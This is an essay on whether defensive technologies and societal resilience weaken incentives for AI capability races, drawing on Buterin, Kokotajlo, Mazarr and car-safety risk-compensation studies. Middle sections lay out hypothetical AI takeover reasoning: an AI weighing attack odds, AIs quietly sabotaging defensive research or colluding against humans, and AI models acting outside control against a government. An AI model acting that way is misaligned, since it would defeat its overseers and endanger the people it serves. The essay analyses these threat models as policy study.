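# Whether societal resilience from defensive AI lowers the stakes of capability races

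## Resilience, races and what is at stake in them

Societal resilience to artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm caused by AI systems or by people using them. Disaster planners and climate policymakers used similar ideas long before AI policymakers did. Some writers argue that a country able to withstand AI-designed diseases, AI-run cyberattacks and AI-written propaganda would have less to fear from a rival with better AI, and so less reason to rush to develop its own. Other writers expect good defences to encourage the rush. The two groups often mean different things by "resilience", "race" and "stakes", and defining these terms resolves part of their disagreement.

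### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful definitions. It describes harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, and that use causes an initial harm and then wider damage. Many AI safety measures act early in the chain, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it. Adaptation acts on the rest, reducing the expected damage without changing which AI capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

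Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. AI can now write these emails in bulk. A company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details, and it can reduce the number of successful attempts by training staff and flagging suspicious messages. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in steals worthless files. None of these measures changes the model that wrote the emails. Climate policy has a similar split between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

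Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt, which means spotting a new risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, checking whether it worked and starting again. A hospital adapts when it fixes last year's software flaws, and a hospital system is resilient if it has the engineers, money and authority to fix next year's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, defines resilience slightly more widely, as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. In practice the two definitions cover much the same measures.

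"Holding fixed" the capabilities is a sensible simplification for comparing flood barriers or spam filters, but it matters a great deal in a race. Anyone who says that resilience slows a race, or speeds one up, is rejecting that assumption, because they are saying that developers change how fast they build in response to the defences. Bernardi and colleagues saw the danger and warned in a closing statement that adaptation should not leave developers free to make risky deployment decisions.

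### What a defence looks like

Three domains come up repeatedly: disease, software and information. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) proposes a defence for each. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes "defensive acceleration", which means deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with engineered germs in 2030.

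Buterin would protect against disease by filtering and ventilating indoor air and treating it with UVC, short-wave ultraviolet light that inactivates microbes. Clean air works passively, even against a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold. If so, a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to three others would die out, because each patient would infect fewer than one person on average. This guess assumes that the equipment is already installed.

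For software, the defence is AI that finds and repairs flaws before an attacker uses them, and it already exists in early forms. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for previously unknown vulnerabilities and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They also describe the AI Cyber Challenge, in which leading AI companies work with the US government on systems to secure critical software. Buterin expects that developers will eventually run such tools on every program before release, and that attackers will then find little to exploit in the most important code.

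The information example, a Taiwanese phone app called Message Checker, is more modest. It scans messages on the user's own device and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Buterin wants people to have much stronger versions, AI models that run locally and under their owner's control, to help them when they face very persuasive AI.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm. They rate the procedures organisations follow after a cyberattack as fairly mature, and the tools for detecting AI-generated content as still at an early stage. They add that attackers can use tools for finding software flaws as easily as defenders can.

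### Races, and two things that "stakes" can mean

A capability race is a competition between states or companies to build the most capable AI first, in which each side's speed pushes the others to hurry. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, models two actors competing to develop a technology that endangers both of them. In each period, an actor can wait until it understands the technology better, build the most capable version its knowledge allows, or build a weaker version that is safer because the actor understands it better. The paper examines how cutting corners depends on the actors' relative technical knowledge, how much performance they give up for safety, and how hostile they are to each other.

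People who call such a race "high-stakes" may mean either of two things. The first is the winner–loser gap, or how much better off a competitor is for coming first than for coming second. People who worry about this gap fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the worst case as a sudden leap in which the first discoverer also finds every further improvement before anyone else and takes over everything. The second is the shared harm, or the damage to every side if hastily built AI fails or is misused. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States is so intent on beating China that it neglects safety, and the resulting AI kills Americans and Chinese alike.

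A state has more reason to hurry when the gap between winning and losing is large, and more reason to take care when the shared harm from a failure is large. In an invented example, coming first is worth 100 to a state, coming second is worth 20, and both sides get 0 if the new AI fails badly. If the state takes care, it has a 50 per cent chance of coming first and the chance of failure is 10 per cent. If it hurries while its rival does not, those chances rise to 80 and 30 per cent. Taking care is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 54 on average, and hurrying is worth 0.7 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 58.8, so without added defences the state hurries.

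| What the defences do | Value of taking care | Value of hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Raise second place from 20 to 70 | 76.5 | 65.8 |
| Soften failure from 0 to 50 | 59.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 81.5 | 80.8 |

Defences that make it more bearable to come second encourage a state to be careful, while those that reduce the harm from its own failures make haste more attractive, even though everybody is better protected. A defence that does both leaves caution and haste almost equally attractive, so slightly different numbers could favour either. Much real defence probably does both. Clean indoor air, for example, protects a population against a rival's engineered virus and against one that escaped through its own side's carelessness. Whether resilience lowers the stakes of a race therefore depends on which stakes a particular defence reduces, and by how much.

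### Good in itself, and good for slowing races

Hardly anyone opposes making societies more resilient. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will transform the world within a decade or so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect something closer to the gradual spread of electricity. The two papers disagree about most of the long-run future, but Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by people from both sides, says that deploying AI may help build resilience, because defenders can learn to use it against cyberattacks and other AI-enabled threats. Jamie Bernardi, the first-listed author of a paper on societal adaptation, uses cars as an example of adaptation in AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles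 kept growing, and he credits seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

Agreement in principle has not led to much funding. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, according to Bengio and colleagues, while Stargate, an OpenAI infrastructure project, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. The largest pledge they list, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, also covers other causes. They attribute part of the shortfall to incentives, since the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it.

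None of this bears on whether resilience calms a race. A country could have good reasons to filter its air and repair its software while its AI companies kept racing exactly as before. The claim about races needs its own argument, and it comes in two forms that people tend to confuse.

The claim that resilience reduces racing could mean that well-defended competitors should race less, because going slower would now serve their own interests better, or that they will in fact race less. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) draws the underlying distinction between what competitors do and what serves their interests. She grants that many people are building AI very fast, but says it doesn't follow that speed is the best selfish strategy. She gives the example of chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The title refers to cities hauling wooden horses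 through their own gates, each determined to get its horse in before its enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

Grace objects to using the word "race" as an excuse for imposing risks on other people and for giving up on coordination. The same distinction between "should" and "will" applies to claims about defence. The table above compares payoffs, so it addresses whether actors should race, and readers can check it by asking whether the numbers are realistic. A claim about whether they will race also depends on decision-makers noticing that the payoffs have changed, believing it, and caring about those payoffs more than about whatever else drives them. An air filter that would blunt a rival's weapon won't reassure a defence minister who doubts that it works. Conversely, a government that overrates its defences might race less without having better reason to.

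### Who holds what

Buterin takes the calming view that a leading AI's power to dominate everyone else is "a knob" that societies can turn down by building defences and spreading the technology widely. He thinks "we must race to beat China" is a riskier attitude than it looks. Alongside these defences, he wants to slow superintelligent AI, possibly through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

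Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that resilience can lower the stakes enough. He expects power to concentrate too much, and thinks that even a six-month lead would probably be too big for defenders to make up, though he agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defensive technology. He favours agreement, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that he and his co-authors want an international deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

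A third group worries about risk compensation, the habit of taking more risk because something has become safer. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell shows how an AI developer could respond to an improvement in safety by building more capable and more dangerous systems. He says he doesn't know how large the effect is for AI. He opens with the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

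Another objection comes from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. On this view, defensive AI becomes one more thing for states to compete over. Bengio and colleagues point out that flaw-finding tools are also useful to attackers, which gives the objection some support.

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the overarching approach to catastrophic risk, and think that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) nearly reverse Buterin's order of events. They argue that humans need an ecosystem for living alongside AI while keeping meaningful control of their affairs, and that competing powers must first have stable enough relations to make building it possible.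 If they are right, resilience depends partly on a calmer race and can't be counted on to produce one.

Buterin's remark about beating China is mostly about what competitors should do, while Trammell's model is about what a developer would do, so both could be right about the same country. Its defences might give it good reason to slow down, while its AI companies might speed up because they felt safer.

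## The case that strong defences weaken the motive to race

According to the argument that defences calm a race, competitors hurry partly because they fear that whoever builds the best AI first could dominate or destroy everyone else. How much a winner could do to the others depends on how well they can defend themselves, and much better defences than today's are possible. A society that had them would lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to take risks to come first.

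No author sets out the whole chain in this form. Buterin comes closest, but most of his reply to *AI 2027* concerns whether a superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and he discusses racing only in one short paragraph near the end. Few people would dispute the second step, but the first is a claim about what governments and companies are thinking, and Buterin offers little evidence for it.

### Fear of the winner

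In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described a self-reinforcing race in which several countries and giant companies keep speeding up because each thinks that winning would let it take over the world. He was presenting other people's case for a single central AI project, but he didn't dispute the description. He also thinks the fear of such a takeover extends well beyond libertarians, since many people could accept their own government running the world but far fewer would accept a major government picked at random.

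Whether the winner could take over depends on how its lead changes over time. Buterin argues that a lead stays the same in proportion if every AI grows exponentially, and widens if growth itself speeds up. Suppose capability doubles every six months and one competitor is six months ahead. It is twice as capable as its rival today and will still be twice as capable in five years. If progress accelerates until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Buterin said that ordinary political theory favours many AIs in many hands, each keeping the others in check, but that superintelligence could easily upset such a balance.

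The second step is that a winner's power depends on other people's defences, and Buterin thinks this holds for politics in general. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wrote that democratic and liberal systems do best where defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. The d in "d/acc" stands for "decentralized" and "democratic" as well as "defensive", because he doesn't want the defences to give a central authority more power. Medieval castles, for example, were good defences but belonged to lords. Buterin's models are Switzerland and Zomia, the Asian highlands whose people long lived outside any state's control.

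Decentralisation matters here because he thinks the danger often comes from central authorities. He cites Covid, which he thinks may have started with government-funded research, and which the World Health Organization took years to recognise as airborne. The same concern applies between countries, since a defence that a rival government can switch off won't reassure anyone who fears that government.

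### Superpowers for both sides

In his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin grants, for the sake of argument, nearly everything in the scenario up to the catastrophe. He objects that the scenario has the leading AI become godlike while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they are. Its infographic shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and mind uploading, even in the ending where everyone dies. A world with those technologies should also be able to protect itself from germs. If the strongest AI can turn the world's fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

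He admits that much of this looks unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But *AI 2027* describes a different world, and he thinks that if it assumes miraculous advances in attack, it must also assume them in defence.

Kokotajlo sees no contradiction. In his picture of 2028, which the published scenario leaves mostly unstated, the leading AI companies absorb their competitors, sign them up as partners or drive them out. AIs still develop the cures, but nearly all of those AIs belong to OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional American leader, or DeepCent, its Chinese rival. If those two strike a deal, they can shut out everyone else. He and Buterin therefore disagree less about the technology than about who owns it, since Buterin's argument requires a second-strongest AI that someone other than the leader controls.

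Kokotajlo's worry about a six-month lead is related. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the frontier even while AI was improving itself very fast, and if at least one of them had an AI that could be trusted. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months, which would drop it out of the leading group.

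Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about how fast AI might take off, answered that a six-month delay "seems fine". Installing physical infrastructure takes years, and so would an AI takeover. If a hostile leader needs four years to build a robot army and defenders need four years to fit out their buildings, defenders who start six months late will have finished seven eighths of the work when the army is ready.

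Davidson's answer works well for air filters, factories and drones, but it is much weaker for software, where a leader could use a flaw the day it found it. It also assumes that defenders start soon after the leader does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doubts that they would. He hadn't read Buterin's post, but he asked where to find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that governments didn't even stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous after Covid, let alone invest heavily in defences.

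### Three conditions

Buterin's claim that defences would work depends on three conditions, which he discusses with reference to Consensus-1, the AI that ends up controlling the world in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

The first is that physical security, including protection against germs and drones, must be in the hands of many separate local authorities that are not all controlled by Consensus-1. Buterin thinks this could go either way. Some countries run their police centrally and others don't. Governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American data-analysis contractor, or they could combine local and open-source technology. He more or less concludes that "we just need to make the right choice".

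In his reply, Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build up its AI-run forces in a way that would survive OpenBrain's AIs turning out to be disloyal. But he expects that it won't, partly because the precautions would slow it down against China. If he is right, the race prevents the defences that would have eased it, and someone has to slow down a little before the argument can apply.

The second condition is that Consensus-1 cannot hack every other country's or city's defences and disable them all at once. Buterin admits that he is unusually optimistic here. He expects cybersecurity to favour defenders in the end, after a dangerous period when only attackers have a superintelligent bug-finder. Part of his evidence is a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this deserves limited weight because he took it from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. He has a better argument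 that needs no data. *AI 2027* has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't produce code without such flaws, he says, superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes.

Buterin still held this view in September 2026, with more conditions. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes him calling cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring" once people organise themselves properly. In his view, AI should be able to prove mathematically that a program is secure. Someone must first define "secure", though, and he conceded that a definition can run past a thousand lines and still omit something important. A year earlier he had been relaxed about bugs in the less critical parts of a system, but by 2026 he thought developers had to verify the whole program. He pointed out that nearly 90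 per cent of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, which suggests that he is sincere but also gives him a reason to hope he is right.

The third condition is that Consensus-1 must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin proposes a more fragmented media landscape and personal AI that is loyal to its user. Since getting everyone to adopt such tools within a few years would be very hard, he would settle for equipping the politicians, officials and company staff who make the important decisions. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

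Kokotajlo agrees up to this point, but he can't see who would supply the adviser. In his scenario, no rival company has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. DeepCent's AI might be capable enough, but DeepCent raced just as hard and its AI is untrustworthy too. American leaders wouldn't take advice from a Chinese AI anyway, and he thinks they would be right not to.

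Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, extended the worry to every kind of defence. In *AI 2027*, AIs would develop all the defensive technologies, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a defence would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a bad version. Having more AI companies wouldn't necessarily help, because companies that train on similar data with similar methods may get AIs with similar faults.

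Davidson thought this kind of sabotage would be hard to hide. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the AI's list left out an excellent idea that the experts had found, that would be some evidence of disloyalty, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted anyone would act on such evidence. He said OpenAI could be doing much more to prevent a concentration of power, but its failure to do so hasn't persuaded the public that it is evil, because people disagree about what it ought to do. An AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought a company whose whole staff wanted defences would have far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different,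 but he expected the leadership to trust the AI.

Finnveden worried that even AIs from separate companies might cooperate against humans and share the gains. Davidson replied that only one of them would have to inform on the others, and that humans could make it an offer backed by courts and contracts. Finnveden supports trying this, but he puts the chance that humans would make a good enough offer below 50 per cent, even if such an offer would work.

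These exchanges are about AIs that turn on their makers, so they are less relevant to a government facing a hostile state with an obedient AI. A country whose own AI is loyal doesn't have to worry that the AI will sabotage its defences. Demski's objection is therefore much stronger against Buterin's hope of surviving a rogue AI than against the idea that a defended country has less to fear from a foreign rival.

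### Attacks that might fail

Buterin says that a biological war against a superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous whatever humans did, and he doesn't think they would win it cleanly. But he argues that a high probability of an attack partly failing might deter an AI from trying, particularly one that already holds a powerful position.

Defences deter an AI more when it values its present position more. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values its present position at 80, complete victory at 100 and the aftermath of a failed attack at 20. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75 per cent, since 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. Defences can therefore deter this AI by pushing the chance below 75 per cent, even if an attack would still probably succeed. An AI that valued its present position at 40 would attack at any chance above 25 per cent, so the same defences would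 deter it much less.

Kokotajlo agrees that the three conditions could prevent a sudden, total victory, and says he has a gut feeling that real events would be messier than his scenario. But he denies that the conditions would stop Consensus-1 from winning in the end. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

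His objection implies a higher value for a failed attack in the example. An AI with an enormous army loses little if its first attempt fails, because it can try again. If failure is worth 70 to it instead of 20, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above one in three. Strong defences therefore work well as a deterrent when the attacker has something to lose from failure, but poorly when it is so strong that failure only delays it. Governments racing for a decisive strategic advantage hope to become that strong, or fear that a rival will.

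### Winning as a danger

In his policy discussion, Buterin gives a further reason not to race, one that doesn't depend on how good anyone's defences are. He sees "a source of risk", rather than a safety buffer, in the plan many people in AI favour, which is for a well-meaning laboratory to get so far ahead that nobody dangerous can catch up. Everyone would then depend on one AI staying loyal, and nobody else could respond if it didn't. He expects politics to tie such an AI closely to the armed forces, which would make its loyalty harder to secure. Even in the good ending of *AI 2027*, where the United States slows down in time, he can't see how humanity would stop depending on a single superintelligent mind.

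Kokotajlo agrees with him that no single AI should dominate, and wants countries to govern the technology together. He thinks this is reasonably likely to work even if attackers generally beat defenders, so they reach a similar view of racing from opposite beliefs about defence. The claim here is that winning is worse than it looks. A reader who expects every air filter and software check to fail could still accept it, unlike the fourth step of the argument, which was that defences make losing more bearable.

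Buterin's reasoning also limits how much anyone can relax, because he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. For that reason he opposes treating open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as simply bad, although he wouldn't speed up frontier AI just because someone was doing it openly. On this view a country can safely be a few months behind but not three years behind, so it has a reason to stop sprinting for a lead and also a reason to keep up. If every competitor keeps up with the fastest, the fastest still determines how quickly they all move.

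Buterin treats slowing down AI development as a separate aim from building defences. He considers superintelligence less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. In the d/acc essay he says the most compelling criticism of his ideas came from AI safety researchers, who asked what use a list of defences is if artificial general intelligence is three years away. If he became convinced that legal liability for AI harms was too weak a tool, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no country could keep its own machines running while the others stopped. That makes a pause much easier for a racer to accept than one in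 which each side has to trust the other to switch off.

Buterin still wants to give defenders more time. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he backed a decision by Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. He wrote that the world needs as long as possible to check old code and verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. He preferred limits on what a model can do to limits on who may use it. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he calls his own arguments speculative and says that nobody should act on them as though they were near-certain.

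### Resilience in place of sabotage

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, puts resilience at the centre of a strategy for the United States and China. He is responding to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They want states to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, either by covertly spoiling training runs or by physically attacking data centres. Mazarr doesn't find the threat credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that governments would have no clear threshold for when to strike, and that each side would become almost paranoid about the other.

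His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes, and with restraint in using new AI powers to subjugate others. The United States would collect better intelligence on foreign AI projects and on accidents and misuse, and would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to disable by dispersing and hardening its AI infrastructure and by giving the rest of society much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at operating when systems fail.

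Mazarr takes his model from the Cold War, when, in his account, peace rested on each side's ability to absorb a nuclear first strike and still retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would reverse this by making the threat of striking first the basis of stability. A country that could absorb an AI-enabled attack and still retaliate would restore the Cold War basis for stability.

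This resembles Buterin's point about deterrence, but Mazarr wants to remove the temptation to start a preventive war. He doesn't ask anyone to build AI more slowly, and his plan commits the United States to staying at least level with its rivals. His strategy might remove much of the panic from the competition while leaving its speed about the same.

The argument also rests on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment offers anyone total dominance. He concedes that a sharp threshold could change everything. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says AI will probably start to improve much more quickly within a year or two, as it automates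 AI research. He warns that large numbers of AI models, acting together outside anyone's control, might attempt to bring down a government as early as 2027. He would probably slow AI development now. If he is right, Mazarr's gradual path may be very short, and would end before most of the resilience measures were in place.

Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to invest in resilience, but their argument is not about races. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they compare resilience with nonproliferation, or trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. They worry about criminals and terrorists, and about the powers governments would take on in trying to keep those capabilities from them.

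Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no such bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, adversaries can match frontier models within months, and open-weight models are at most a few months behind. Restrictions might therefore delay adversaries by a few months. For a longer delay, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish, and a breakthrough that made training cheap could still make those controls ineffective.

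Kapoor and Narayanan use software security as an example of resilience. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding certain flaws. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems, so software became safer without a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that there was harm along the way, as when 15-year-olds took major shopping sites and search engines offline in the early years of the internet. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids, which are still poorly defended, at real risk.

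The evidence on how fast capabilities spread bears on the motive to race. If a rival catches up within months, a developer gains less from sprinting than it hopes, and Buterin's world of several closely matched competitors looks more plausible than Kokotajlo's. The evidence doesn't settle their dispute, because Kokotajlo expects the gap to matter most when AI is improving fastest, and past experience covers only slower periods.

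Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments haven't built the defences already. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and decades of accumulated procedure have left the US federal government bad at all of these. Restrictions on AI companies are easier, because the president can often impose them alone and the burden falls on the companies. Ordering a race is attractive for similar reasons, since a president can announce a national AI programme quickly, while hardening thousands of hospitals takes years of cooperation from people he doesn't control.

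### Would a racer be moved?

If good defences existed, competitors would have less reason to hurry, but only some would slow down. The most likely to do so is a reluctant competitor, which races because it thinks the leader would overpower it and would gladly stop if it thought otherwise.

Even a government that would rather not race has to believe the defences work before it will hold back. Mazarr writes that in any strategic balance perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a government expecting sudden, all-or-nothing advantages might lash out even if it were wrong. Confidence in the defences will be hard to establish because the attacks that matter most are ones nobody has seen yet, so no test can show that a defence would stop them. The most prominent advocate of the defences also calls his own case speculative. Many ministers would rather race needlessly, which wastes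 money and adds to a danger that everyone shares, than risk losing the country by trusting defences that fail.

Fear may not be driving the present race. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts, by most accounts, see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Both countries are still investing extremely fast. If his reading is right, defences that removed the fear of subjugation would remove a motive that isn't yet contributing much to the race. They would be more useful for guarding against a later panic.

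Other racers want to win. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that a journalist at a golf tournament in Ireland on 13 September 2026 asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter rules. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead: "Whoever wins AI wins." An executive order he signed in November 2025 describes a race for "global technological dominance" and compares the task to the Manhattan Project.

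A politician can say such things out of fear, ambition or a wish to sound strong, and the words alone don't show which. To the extent that the motive is ambition, better defences at home won't weaken it, because a safe country can want to dominate others as much as a frightened one. Chinese defences could make winning the race less attractive, but only to a president who believed that American AI couldn't get past them. Buterin sees similar ambition in people who build AI. In the 2024 interview, he said that they often have strong megalomaniac tendencies, and that many want to save the world and especially to be the one who saves it. Better defences would give them less opportunity to do so.

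## The case that better defences invite riskier development

Buterin and Mazarr want defences that would make it less frightening to come second. The same defences would reduce the harm from developers' failures, which could tempt developers to build faster or release more.

Economists have argued for fifty years about the size of this response, called risk compensation, mostly using data on car crashes. Philip Trammell applied the idea to AI in 2024 and knew of no attempt to measure it in that field.

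### Drivers and their seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several safety features compulsory in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be about 20 per cent higher without such features. Peltzman looked for this saving in the national figures and couldn't find it. His 1975 study concluded that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and non-fatal accidents had become more common.

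He argued that driving fast saves time but risks injury. Seat belts make a crash less harmful to the driver, so drivers have less reason to slow down, and they drive faster. Some of the resulting harm fell on pedestrians, whom seat belts did not protect.

This reasoning doesn't determine how much extra speed drivers will choose. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) sets out the possibilities for a driver who buys a car with an airbag. The driver could drive as before and take the whole benefit as safety, or speed up until the risk of injury returned to its original level. Most people would presumably do something in between, but a driver who liked speed enough could rationally end up less safe than before.

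A textbook chapter on the traffic-safety site Science Serving Society uses a single number, f, to describe how people respond to a safety measure. The actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour. Suppose engineers expect a better guard rail to cut deaths on impact by 10 per cent. If f is −0.3, changes in how people drive cancel three tenths of the gain, and deaths fall by 7 per cent. If f is −1, they cancel all of it, and if f is below −1, the guard rail makes the road more dangerous.

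### How much drivers give back

Later researchers have mostly found a smaller offsetting response than Peltzman did. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

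In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He adds that his critics accept that drivers respond and dispute only how much. Trammell repeats a well-known thought experiment in which every steering wheel has a metal spike aimed at the driver's chest, which would obviously make people drive more carefully.

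Winston and his co-authors thought that national and state figures couldn't show whether safety devices lead people to take more risks, because careful drivers are more likely to buy safer cars. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on the chance or severity of an accident, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

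That inference is weaker than it sounds, because the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. That is far too few to detect the 20 per cent cut in injuries that government engineers had expected from early airbags. Airbags also don't prevent crashes, so if their owners had been driving much more aggressively, they should have had more crashes. The result for antilock brakes, which ought to prevent collisions, fits the theory better, although some drivers may have used them wrongly.

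Seat belts are the most studied case. According to Maheshri and Winston's *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026), crash tests and police reports suggest that wearing one cuts the risk of death by 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole states find reductions of around 10 per cent. They regard the gap as a warning against methods that ignore drivers' behaviour. Risk compensation is only one possible cause of the gap. Belt wearers may have been more careful to begin with, and studies of police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash.

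The state studies also rely on laws, which change only some people's habits. Suppose half of drivers already wear a belt, a belt halves the chance of dying, and a new law raises the share to 70 per cent. Deaths then fall by about 13 per cent, even if nobody drives differently. A seat-belt law can therefore have a small effect without any risk compensation.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, accounted for actual belt use and found a smaller benefit than the government's official estimate, but no significant support for the idea that drivers compensate by driving less carefully. FORRT's entry under the same title, in an online record of replications, lists one replication of the study, which succeeded. That replication linked the stricter type of law, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5 to 9 per cent fewer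 deaths among vehicle occupants.

The strongest evidence for Peltzman comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. NASCAR suits this research because the same drivers race on the same tracks in the same weather while the safety of their cars changes, as Russell Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that drivers became more reckless as cars became safer. Jayski's *Study* (2007), an article on a racing news site, reports that total injuries still fell, because the extra accidents offset only part of the added protection. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews.

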